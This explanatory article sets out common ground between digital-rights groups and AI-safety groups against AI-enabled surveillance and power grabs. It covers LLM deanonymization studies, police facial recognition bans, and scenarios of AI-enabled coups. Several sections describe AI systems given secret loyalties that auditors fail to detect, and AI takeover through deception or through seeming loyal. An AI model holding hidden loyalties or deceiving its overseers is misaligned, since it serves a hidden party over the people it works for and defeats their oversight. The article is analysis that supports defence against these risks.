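# Opposition to AI-enabled surveillance and power grabs as common ground between digital-rights and AI-safety groups

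## Who are the two camps, and what does AI change about surveillance?

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of information about whole populations without individual suspicion. Digital-rights groups have fought it for decades, most visibly by opposing police facial recognition, spyware and government databases. Some people who worry about catastrophic harm from advanced AI now oppose it too, because they fear that a small group could use AI to seize power or keep it permanently. Can these concerns support a single alliance? Do the AI-safety groups' own proposals for central control of AI undercut such an alliance?

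### The two camps

Digital-rights groups defend privacy, free expression and due process against states and companies. The best known in the United States are the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Access Now works internationally, and European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of European associations. These groups mostly work through lawsuits, local ordinances and legislation. ACLU lawyers, for example, represented Timothy Carpenter in *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. Digital-rights groups see AI as the newest tool in a dispute they have long had with states and companies. The ACLU of Northern California's *How Policymakers Can Make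 Sure AI Protects Civil Rights* is typical in calling for a ban on AI-powered mass surveillance and on AI making life-altering decisions in policing, criminal justice or immigration.

AI-safety groups worry mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to a programme of technical research on how to give AI systems the right objectives, constrain them and inspect their inner workings. Campaigning organisations propose international treaties and regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models). The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training such models. Encode lobbies for AI laws in the United States,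 and ControlAI, based in London, campaigns for an international prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute also funds publicity, and has paid for 30 projects to produce AI-safety content, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A digital-rights case usually begins with someone the police have already tracked or arrested, while an AI-safety campaign often begins with a system nobody has built yet. Much of the distrust between the two camps comes from this difference.

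### Why they have distrusted each other

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the Berlin-based digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch objects to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, which has shaped much AI-safety thinking. They argue that under this view, even a 1% chance of human extinction, multiplied by a virtually endless line of future generations, outweighs any harm that falls only on people alive today. By that calculation, no number of wrongful arrests could matter more than the extinction risk. They conclude that real dialogue is impossible while one side's method guarantees that its own concern comes first.

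They are also suspicious of the money involved, pointing to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, directed to AI-safety research. They add that a risk that threatens no current business model is convenient for AI companies. Their colleague Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that AI companies flood the debate with possible future harms, whereas cigarette makers in the 1950s sowed doubt about evidence of harm. That essay dates from April 2026, so the dispute has continued well past 2023.

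Engineers also have complaints about the field of AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe their "scoping" argument, that calls for justice or inclusion may be right and still give no guidance to someone who has to change how a model works. They contrast it with the "distraction" argument, that extinction scenarios draw talent, funding and attention away from harms already under way. To measure the resulting divide, they sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety, ethics and mixed groups, then mapped co-authorship. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. The map covers academics and cannot show whether campaigners are in contact with each other, but it does suggest that the two camps take their expert advice from people who seldom work together. The subject matter overlaps more than the authorship. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*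 (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

AlgorithmWatch's objection applies much more to longtermism than to the fear of a power grab, since people can oppose a coup without considering future generations. Loi and colleagues criticize longtermists for neglecting a plausible route to catastrophe in which human rights violations erode democracy, the erosion ruins cooperation, and societies then cannot deal with existential threats. Though Loi and colleagues probably didn't intend this, an AI-safety group that accepted their argument would have a reason to care about surveillance today because of its own concern about existential threats.

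In March 2026, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity called AI-enabled domestic surveillance and similar abuses "no less catastrophic than bioweapons" (Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*). The researcher wanted companies to track and report these abuses in the same way.

### Collection was cheap, people were not

Surveillance requires someone to collect information, read it, link it to a person and to other records, and act on it. Computers made collection easy long ago, since phones record where their owners go and payment cards record what they buy. In *AI and Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which yields a record of where someone went and whom they met, from spying, which yields what they said. Spyware could capture the conversations on a phone, but a person still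 had to read or listen to them.

Even rich agencies had far too few people to review what they collected. At NGA's *GEOINT 2018 Symposium* (2018), the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, recalled a projection that reviewing all the expected images by hand would take eight million analysts. Authoritarian states dealt with the same problem by recruiting. According to the post on Windows on Theory, one percent of East Germany's population informed for the Stasi, in addition to its full-time staff.

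### A worked example: following one car

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, privacy specialists Bankston and Soltani (2014) tried to put a price on the protection that the cost of labour gave against surveillance. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS device that police had fixed to a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", but he gave no figures.

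An FBI agent of average experience cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits for 2,600 working hours, or roughly $50 an hour. Following a car without being noticed takes five vehicles, one for each direction the target might turn and a fifth to run ahead. With one agent per car and $5 an hour to run each car, that comes to $275 an hour. A GPS device needs two agents for an hour to fit it and another hour to remove it, which is $200 of labour, plus a $40 monthly service fee. The total is $240 whether the tracking lasts a day or a month, so the hourly cost falls the longer it lasts. Phone companies charged police a fee to report a customer's location.

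| Method | Cost per hour, 1 day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-car covert team | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone data (AT&T) | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone data (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Over a single day, GPS is about 28 times cheaper than the team of cars, the comparison Soltani (2014) used in *The Cost of Surveillance* to summarise the paper. Over the 28 days of the *Jones* case, it is about 770 times cheaper. As a rule of thumb for courts, Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less, though they admitted that a factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary. GPS easily meets this threshold and the beeper does not, which fits how the Supreme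 Court had treated the two.

These are rough historical estimates, and the phone charges date from 2009. Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of acquiring the location data, not the cost of reviewing it or using it in an investigation. That omission hardly matters for one suspect, because a detective can read a month of one car's movements, but the cost of review was what prevented police from monitoring a million cars.

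### What happens when analysis is cheap as well

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do much of that reading. The best measurements so far are of how well they identify anonymous people online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, gave an AI agent a summary of what was left, and let it search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while the same work could take a human investigator hours.

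Even two hours of an agent's time would cost $100 at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour. That is 25 times the cost of the most expensive automated attempt, well past their tenfold threshold. They wrote the rule only for location tracking, though they hoped it might be useful elsewhere.

Lermen and colleagues then built a larger-scale version. One model extracts identifying details from a user's posts, a search step finds the most similar profiles in a database, and further models pick the likeliest match and rate their confidence in it. They tested it by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. Search alone found 4.4%, and an older method that compares fixed attributes such as employer and city found 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from having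 a model compare the candidates, which used to require an investigator.

It is less certain how well this would work on people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had published their own identities, so they were probably careless about clues, and Lermen and colleagues warn that the hit rates may overstate how often the system would identify ordinary users. A harder test split individual Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles each, and the system correctly rejoined only 2.8% of them at the same 99% standard. The main trials also guaranteed that every target had a match in the pool, which would not be true of a real dragnet search. The fewer true matches there are, the larger the share of the system's guesses that will be wrong.

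The estimates for video are rougher but support the same conclusion. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, from March 2026, the host supposed that a model looks at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras, at 1,000 tokens (the units of data that models process) per frame and ten cents per million tokens. That would cost about $30 billion a year, or about $315 per camera. The hourly cost per camera would be under four cents, compared with $50 for the agent. The estimate leaves out the cost of getting access to the cameras, most of which no government controls, and of moving and storing the pictures. He also assumed that the price drops tenfold every year, which is a guess. But even if the model cost a hundred times more than estimated, it would still be cheaper than the agent.

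AI has also changed how records are linked. Older police and intelligence software joined databases by finding the same name or phone number in both. According to Just Security's 2026 analysis *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, language models can connect records through the substance and style of what somebody wrote, and they can process unsorted reports and transcripts. An analyst can also start with a trait, such as being likely to attend a protest, and search the data for people who have it. In a January 2026 essay quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the extreme case as a complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

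People remain most visible in the step of acting on the results, although software already does much of that work. Flock Safety, an American company, scans 20 billion vehicles a month with its number-plate readers and alerts police officers within seconds, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. An officer still makes the stop, but it is doubtful that the officer works as a check. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six policing, surveillance and military systems, including Flock's in the United States and others in Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that one of the features enabling authoritarian practices was users' failure to follow the rules for human oversight, which made the oversight ineffective.

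Cheap analysis does not give a government new data or change what the law permits. But Soltani warned in 2014 that once the cost of surveillance neared zero, only outdated laws would be left to limit it. American law has a wide gap, because US agencies hold that the warrant rule in *Carpenter* covers records they compel a company to produce but not records they buy. Salon (2026) reported that the FBI's director confirmed to Congress in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data, including location histories. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance. If the definition covers analysis as well as collection, running a language model over the purchased records of a whole population is mass surveillance.

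## Do the two camps fear the same thing?

A government could use a language model to search the records it has bought about everyone for welfare fraud, for protesters, or for the people most likely to resist a president who refuses to leave office. Digital-rights groups know a good deal about the first two uses. Some AI-safety researchers now worry about the third, in addition to their field's older fear that AI systems will take power without a person directing them.

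These fears are easier to compare under separate names. In official abuse, officials violate people's rights through existing institutions. In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI to replace the people whose cooperation they would otherwise need. In an AI takeover, AI systems take control for themselves.

| | Official abuse | AI-enabled power grab | AI takeover |
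|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Police, intelligence agencies, welfare offices | A head of state, military official or AI company leader | AI systems with goals their makers did not intend |
| Means | Databases, cameras and legal powers they already have | AI that does the work of soldiers, officials and engineers | Deception, hacking, control of institutions that depend on AI |
| Time scale | Now | Once AI outperforms top human experts | The same, or a slow slide |
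| Point of no return | Usually none, while courts and elections work | When the ruler no longer needs anyone who could refuse | When people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off |
| Standard remedy | Warrants, bans, data-protection law, lawsuits | Dividing control over AI, and auditing it | Research on AI's goals, testing, limits on development |

Official abuse often starts with something mundane. Moscow introduced a face-recognition system called Sfera to speed up payment on the metro. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, police had used it to find and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them before big holidays, when no protest was under way. Democratic institutions can stop such abuse, but only if they find out about it. As Barez, Friend and colleagues note in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*,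 legislators learned of secret risk scores for Dutch welfare claimants and American air travellers only after leaks. Officials can reverse a problem once they learn of it. Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck, its software for detecting welfare fraud, after a series of bias audits. Of the six systems Sania and colleagues studied, it was the only one that officials had formally dismantled.

AI-safety researchers put much more weight on whether people can recover from a harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) class AI surveillance that gives a government control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, which people could eventually recover from. They class a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. The surveillance could be identical in both cases, but the second regime is entrenched, meaning that elections, courts,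 protest or defection can no longer end its hold on power.

Power grabs are a recent addition to AI-safety thinking, and they closely resemble AI takeovers. The post *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares the two. In both cases, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power, either for itself if it is misaligned (if its goals differ from what people intended) or for a small group that controls it. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post on power concentration, records the complaint that most real takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power, so nobody could tell the two apart at the time. The remedies differ, though, because research that makes AI reliably obedient helps against an AI takeover but doesn't stop a would-be dictator from using obedient AI to seize power.

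Either threat could develop without a single dramatic event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets have served people mainly because they needed people's work. As AI replaces that work, people could gradually and permanently lose influence, even if no AI system plots to take it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rose Hadshar described a version in which elections continue but a handful of human oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The real "point of no return" would therefore be less clear-cut than it appears in the table, and people might recognise it only years later.

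### Why coups have needed so many people

The most detailed account of the power grab is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for Forethought, an Oxford research institute. It starts from the premise that even dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policy, and most of the population to keep working, and that any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempt one, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

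Plotters don't necessarily need most of the army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Davidson explained why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each tries to be on the side that will win. The plotters seize a radio station and some important buildings, and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, everyone believes it, which makes it true. One-tenth of an army can win this way even if the other nine-tenths prefer the old government, because loyal soldiers can't safely find out how many others are loyal.

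So a coup needs a few people to act and a great many to stand aside, who can later start to resist. Davidson mentioned that discontent after a military coup in Ghana was so widespread that the country returned to more democratic rule.

AI could remove both requirements. Davidson suggested that if 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter would win. By this reasoning, it would be dangerous to instruct military robots to do nothing when in doubt, even though the instruction sounds cautious. After seizing power, the plotter could use AI to replace striking workers and even the original supporters.

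A power grab can also happen more slowly, through an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes one check after another. Davidson gave Venezuela as the clearest complete example and Hungary as a recent case of the same process. Political scientists have been paying more attention to this route for some time. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research finding that democracies now erode more often because leaders accumulate power than because of classic coups, and that digital surveillance helps those leaders suppress opposition. Digital-rights groups would find this version of the power grab the most familiar.

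It may also be the likeliest. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Takeovers by company leaders account for only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that is also based on gut estimates, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

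### Replacing the accomplices

Forethought identifies three ways that AI could let a plotter do without human help, and proposes safeguards for each.

**Openly loyal workforces.** A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. If war seems close, the army may rush to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. Davidson thinks current US law might allow this. Loyal AI in civilian government would also be dangerous. Governments lack the staff to fully use many of their legal powers, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws only against opponents.

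Forethought mainly proposes training AI systems to follow the law, and writing that requirement into government contracts and the documents that define an AI's behaviour. The Pentagon and Anthropic later fell out over contract terms of this kind. Forethought also proposes that orders to large groups of robots need approval from several people, so that no one person controls enough robots for a coup. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens inside their own country, and that each should have a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

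But in a constitutional crisis, people disagree about what the law is. If the robots defer to a supreme court, the court could stage the coup. Forethought suggests that AI could instead predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, though it admits this is less well defined. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, also pointed out that the United States exists because people broke the law, and that an army that enforced the law perfectly would have prevented that.

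A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought worries most about AI company executives. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI. Each generation then builds it into its successor. Years later the military buys equipment that these systems designed, and all of it obeys the chief executive.

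In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very hard to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. The evidence has since become more worrying. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that developers can already train basic secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who see only a model's answers fail to detect them. It also mentions a widely used model that systematically looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior is much less serious than planning a coup. It also doesn't prove that anyone trained the model to do this on purpose, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that was instilled deliberately.

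The proposed safeguards are audits and internal security. Auditors would examine the model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it. Companies would divide development among separate teams and have several people review every change. They would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone could check it for later changes. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was there from the start, so it would have to supplement the audit.

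Researchers disagree about whom to watch. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates nation-states as the most likely to tamper with AI systems, though it covers sabotage as well as secret loyalties. It also acknowledges that executives could face unprecedented temptation if AI suddenly became much more capable. Davidson himself sees serious obstacles for a plotter inside a company. Stored copies of a model could incriminate its makers once someone invents a better test. A modern military would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and making all of them controllable by one company might be too hard.

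A few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than everybody else's and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought argues that once AI speeds up AI research, a few months' head start could become an enormous lead. Executives could also demand versions without safety restrictions for themselves while denying them to their staff.

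Forethought therefore wants companies to disclose what their internal models can do and who is using the computing power. It also wants them to share access, with different rules for different abilities. Strategic advice should be public wherever possible. Hacking tools should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Several government bodies should oversee weapons research, which is too dangerous to publish. Forethought also advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless necessary to reduce other risks, an exception that leaves considerable room for central control.

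A determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards. Forethought responds that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would take it if they had the chance but wouldn't spend years removing obstacles. That is plausible for company executives but less reassuring about elected leaders, since the executive coup in Venezuela was carried out by patiently removing such obstacles.

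### Surveillance before and after a seizure

Surveillance connects official abuse to the power grab because both depend on dealing with opponents. Ball (2026) imagines the early stages in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, where residents of an American city organise against a federal deployment. Agencies use legally bought data to match the organisers' anonymous accounts to real names, then uncover their contacts. The FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that have spent months earning enough trust to join the protesters' private chat groups. The scenario is fictional, but it points towards pre-emptive arrests, and Moscow's police have already carried out a cruder version of these.

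Singh's account of coups suggests why surveillance would matter so much during a seizure of power. Resistance works when enough people know that others will join them. Surveillance lets a government remove the people who would spread that message and frightens the rest into silence. The same tools also help after the seizure. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* lists surveillance, along with persuasion and control technologies, as ways for a small group to hold on to power. A leader who builds a surveillance system to win a second term has therefore also built much of what a dictator would need.

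In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a good counterargument, that rulers who use software to predict dissent face a "calibration dilemma" between missing real threats and flagging harmless people. Suppose a city of ten million people contains 1,000 who would organise resistance, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The police get 900 organisers and about 100,000 harmless people, many of whom now have a grievance. If the police tighten the settings so that the software flags only one harmless person in 10,000, the false alarms fall to about 1,000, but the software might then catch only 400 organisers. Better engineering improves these numbers but doesn't remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare and people change their behaviour to avoid detection.

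Anastasopoulos and Lian see the results in China, where the authorities tighten control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen it. In November 2022, crowds protested against the country's covid restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper. The protesters were hard to punish because they had written nothing forbidden. The government eased the restrictions on 7 December.

This limits prediction, but it applies much less to identifying people who have already protested, which was enough for the police in Moscow. The dilemma also depends on backlash being harmful to the ruler. That is partly because police officers have neighbours and relatives among the people they arrest, and some officers may stop obeying. A ruler with an automated police force would have less reason to care about false alarms. So the calibration dilemma is less reassuring about the future that Forethought describes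 than about today's autocracies.

Surveillance has a weaker connection to an AI takeover. An AI system that took control could presumably use whatever cameras and databases it found. Davidson also pointed out that a president who gave a robot army to an AI that only seemed loyal would make it easier for that AI to take over. But an AI takeover could happen even in a country with excellent privacy law. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes rogue AI as a blind spot in defence planning, because planners assume that the enemy is human. Surveillance law rests on the same assumption.

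### Four remedies compared

Digital-rights groups campaign for warrant rules and facial recognition bans. Forethought's list includes buying from several AI suppliers and auditing for secret loyalties. None of these four measures works against all three threats.

| Remedy | Official abuse | AI-enabled power grab | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant rule | Strong, if it covers bought data | Slows a head of state while courts are independent; does little against a company insider | No real effect |
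| Facial recognition ban | Removes one tool among several | Leaves a would-be ruler with less to inherit; no effect on robots or secret loyalties | Almost no effect |
| Audits for secret loyalties | No effect, since the abuse needs no hidden loyalty | Could expose an insider; useless if a leader demands loyalty openly | Could expose hidden goals; misses gradual disempowerment |
| Several AI suppliers | Little effect, and may blur responsibility | Limits the damage from one compromised supplier; fails if all obey the same leader | Helps if the systems don't share the same flaws |

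A warrant rule requires officials to convince a judge before they search someone's records. The agencies in Ball's scenario can carry on as before unless the rule also covers records they buy. Exemptions are another weakness. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data doesn't apply to intelligence or law enforcement, as Sania and colleagues point out, so it offers no protection from the people most likely to misuse the data. A warrant rule works against an executive coup only until the leader has filled the courts with loyalists. It also doesn't stop a company executive from tampering with the company's own AI, because that doesn't require searching anyone's records.

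A facial recognition ban is narrower than a warrant rule, since police can still follow phones and number plates, but it can do more to slow a power grab. A new ruler can ignore a warrant rule on the first day and search existing databases. If a ban has kept police from setting up cameras and face databases, the ruler has to build them first, which takes time and may alert people. That advantage would shrink if AI made such systems quick to build.

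Audits for secret loyalties target the company insider, whom the other two miss. They would have been irrelevant in Moscow, where nobody needed to hide whom Sfera served. They also fail against a president who openly demands loyal machines, and they may fail against a company whose AI is far ahead of the auditors'. But they also give some protection against an AI takeover, because auditors look for hidden objectives and needn't know in advance whether a person put them there. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can hide goals of their own, since a company could use a huge AI workforce to teach a model to pass specific tests. If he is right, the first serious test of these audits would be against human plotters.

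Buying from several suppliers follows the old practice of dividing an army so that no general commands all of it. Davidson gave the example of a robot that runs on OpenAI's system but can be shut down by Anthropic's. A plotter would have to corrupt both systems. The protection disappears if both suppliers secretly depend on the same underlying AI, or if both sets of robots take orders from the same president. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* states more generally that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. Having more suppliers could even make official abuse worse. Flock Safety's number-plate cameras are owned by a mix of police, businesses and homeowners' associations, and Sania and colleagues found that this fragmented ownership made it hard to hold anyone responsible.

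The two camps' remedies complement each other most when a head of state is trying to seize power. The digital-rights camp's warrant rules and bans make it harder to find and intimidate opponents, while the AI-safety camp's audits and divided procurement make it harder to replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse to take part. The AI-safety remedies add almost nothing against a police force that misuses an ordinary database, and the digital-rights remedies add almost nothing against a rogue AI.

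### Are coup scenarios a distraction?

Many digital-rights advocates would object that this equates speculation with real abuse. Sania and colleagues provide the best evidence for the objection. They argue that AI-enabled authoritarianism is a current risk that needs no highly capable model. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government monitors the Uyghur minority through a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The cameras and data collection are sophisticated, but investigators found that simple rules determine who is detained. Anyone who waits for superhuman AI before worrying about authoritarianism would therefore overlook an existing mass detention programme.

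The probabilities that AI-safety researchers offer don't show that coups deserve more attention than wrongful arrests. Davidson, for example, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, about the same as his figure for an AI takeover, but called the number "very made up". He explained it as roughly two uncertain steps at 40% each, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because there are several routes to a coup.

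Davidson gives a better reply in another interview with 80,000 Hours, where he points out that military coups have been common when people could get away with them and that democracy has been the exception for most of history. The rarity of coups in some countries therefore needs explaining, and if the reason is that soldiers refuse to take part, replacing those soldiers is an obvious danger. This history shows that the motive is ordinary, but not that the technology will work as Forethought expects. The military could, however, deploy loyal robots without the more exotic abilities in Forethought's scenarios.

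There is also a case for doing some work early, because nobody can add a rule about who commands the robots after a coup has succeeded, whereas a city can repeal a bad surveillance policy after the harm appears. The distraction charge is strongest against the stories about company insiders. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* openly assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to judge how dubious that is. The charge is weakest against work on executive coups, because they involve the agencies and databases that digital-rights groups already fight over.

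### Fear of somebody else's power grab

Warnings about power grabs could also encourage power grabs. Someone who believes that a rival is about to take permanent control has a strong reason to act first. In two of Forethought's scenarios, the plotters think they are preventing a disaster. In one, the head of a government AI project fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. In the other, military officers seize power because they are convinced that the civilian government will fatally compromise national security.

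The same logic applies between countries. The two largest routes in nonplus's estimate are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Fear of the autocracy is probably the best argument such a leader could offer for the partnership. Public anger at AI could have a similar effect. Puel (2026) warns in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* that this anger could bring to power people who would make AI an instrument of absolute domination.

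A campaign against power grabs can reduce this danger by asking for rules that bind whoever is in charge, including its own allies, and by being suspicious of any plan that hands control to a trusted party for safekeeping. Forethought hopes that powerful people will accept such rules because none of them yet knows who will be able to seize power, so all benefit from protection against the others. Anyone who pulls clearly ahead will no longer have that reason to accept the rules.

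## How were bans on police facial recognition won, and have they held?

Since May 2019, when San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition, American cities have been testing a rule that binds whoever is in charge. By April 2026, more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions had banned police from using the technology, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. Some places have loosened their rules, and the local bans don't stop federal agents from scanning faces on the same streets.

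### How a face search works

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers describing that face. It compares the template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. Two photographs of the same person usually score high, but so do photographs of people who look alike, and poor-quality images make the scores less reliable. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the software returns the faces that score above it as a candidate list.

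Police mostly run one-to-many searches, in which a detective compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a shop's security camera, with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos. If the suspect isn't in the database, everyone the software lists as a possible match is innocent. In live identification, cameras scan every passer-by and alert police when someone resembles a person on a watchlist. This is a form of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by a bodily trait, without their taking part. EU law forbids police to do this live in public places, with exceptions.

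Even very accurate facial recognition software produces many false alerts when it scans a crowd, because it compares every face with every entry on a watchlist. Suppose police scan 50,000 people in a stadium against a watchlist of 1,000, and the software confuses two different people only once in a million comparisons. Each innocent spectator then has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an alert, which means about 50 false alerts. If ten people on the watchlist are in the stadium and the software recognises nine of them, there are only nine correct alerts.

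| Watchlist entries | Comparisons | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 500 million | 500 | 9 | 2% |

The figures are invented, and a longer watchlist would probably include more of the crowd. Police can also raise the threshold for a match, though the software will then miss more of the people they want. Large databases also produce false matches when police search for a single face. At one error per million comparisons, a search through 250 million photographs would turn up about 250 strangers.

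### San Francisco goes first

San Francisco's ban grew out of a mistake by an automated number-plate reader. In 2009 the reader misidentified Denise Green's Lexus as a stolen car, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city spent $500,000 settling the resulting lawsuits, as Mehrotra reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019). Officials then began to review the city's surveillance tools more widely.

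San Francisco Supervisor Aaron Peskin introduced the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, which ACLU lawyer Matt Cagle helped draft, in January 2019. In April, 25 privacy, civil rights and justice groups wrote to city officials in support. A committee advanced the bill unanimously, and on 14 May the Board of Supervisors passed it by eight votes to one, according to Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019).

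The ordinance bans facial recognition by city departments and makes it harder for them to acquire other surveillance technology. A department needs the Board's approval even to apply for a grant to buy it (Tenth Amendment Center, 2019). Departments must propose rules for the tools they already have, and the city must audit those tools every year. Police must also confirm a plate reader's result with the California Department of Justice before detaining anyone, which might have prevented Green's detention.

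These approval rules follow the ACLU's model law, Community Control Over Police Surveillance, under which elected officials vote on each new tool after a chance for public comment. Campaigners had already tried this approach nearby. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, helped draft similar ordinances for Oakland, Berkeley, Davis, Palo Alto, Santa Clara and the BART rail system, according to Golden Gate Xpress. The approach is still spreading. In August 2026, Urbana, Illinois, began to require council approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*.

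The San Francisco campaigners had the advantage of a wide coalition. The ACLU of Northern California listed 27 supporters, including immigrant, Muslim, Black, gay and transgender organisations, a homelessness coalition and the public defender's racial justice committee. The list also had the local Democratic Socialists and the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit federal power. The campaigners warned that face surveillance would worsen discriminatory policing, discourage civic activity and entangle people with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), so groups with different politics could each join for their own reasons.

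It also helped that San Francisco banned facial recognition before its police had come to rely on it. The police said they weren't using the technology and estimated that complying with the ordinance would take two to four full-time employees, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology*. AI-safety groups want to act at the same stage, but campaigners against AI-enabled coups don't yet have an example like the one Cagle could point to, of Chinese authorities already using facial recognition to track people.

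### Boston, Portland and Maine

Other places copied the ban but set different limits. San Francisco left companies and individuals free to use facial recognition and to give the results to police. In June 2020, Boston banned its departments from using the technology or having a third party run searches at the city's request. Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 by also banning private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. Maine's 2021 statewide law makes an exception for serious crimes, letting police ask certain other agencies to run a search.

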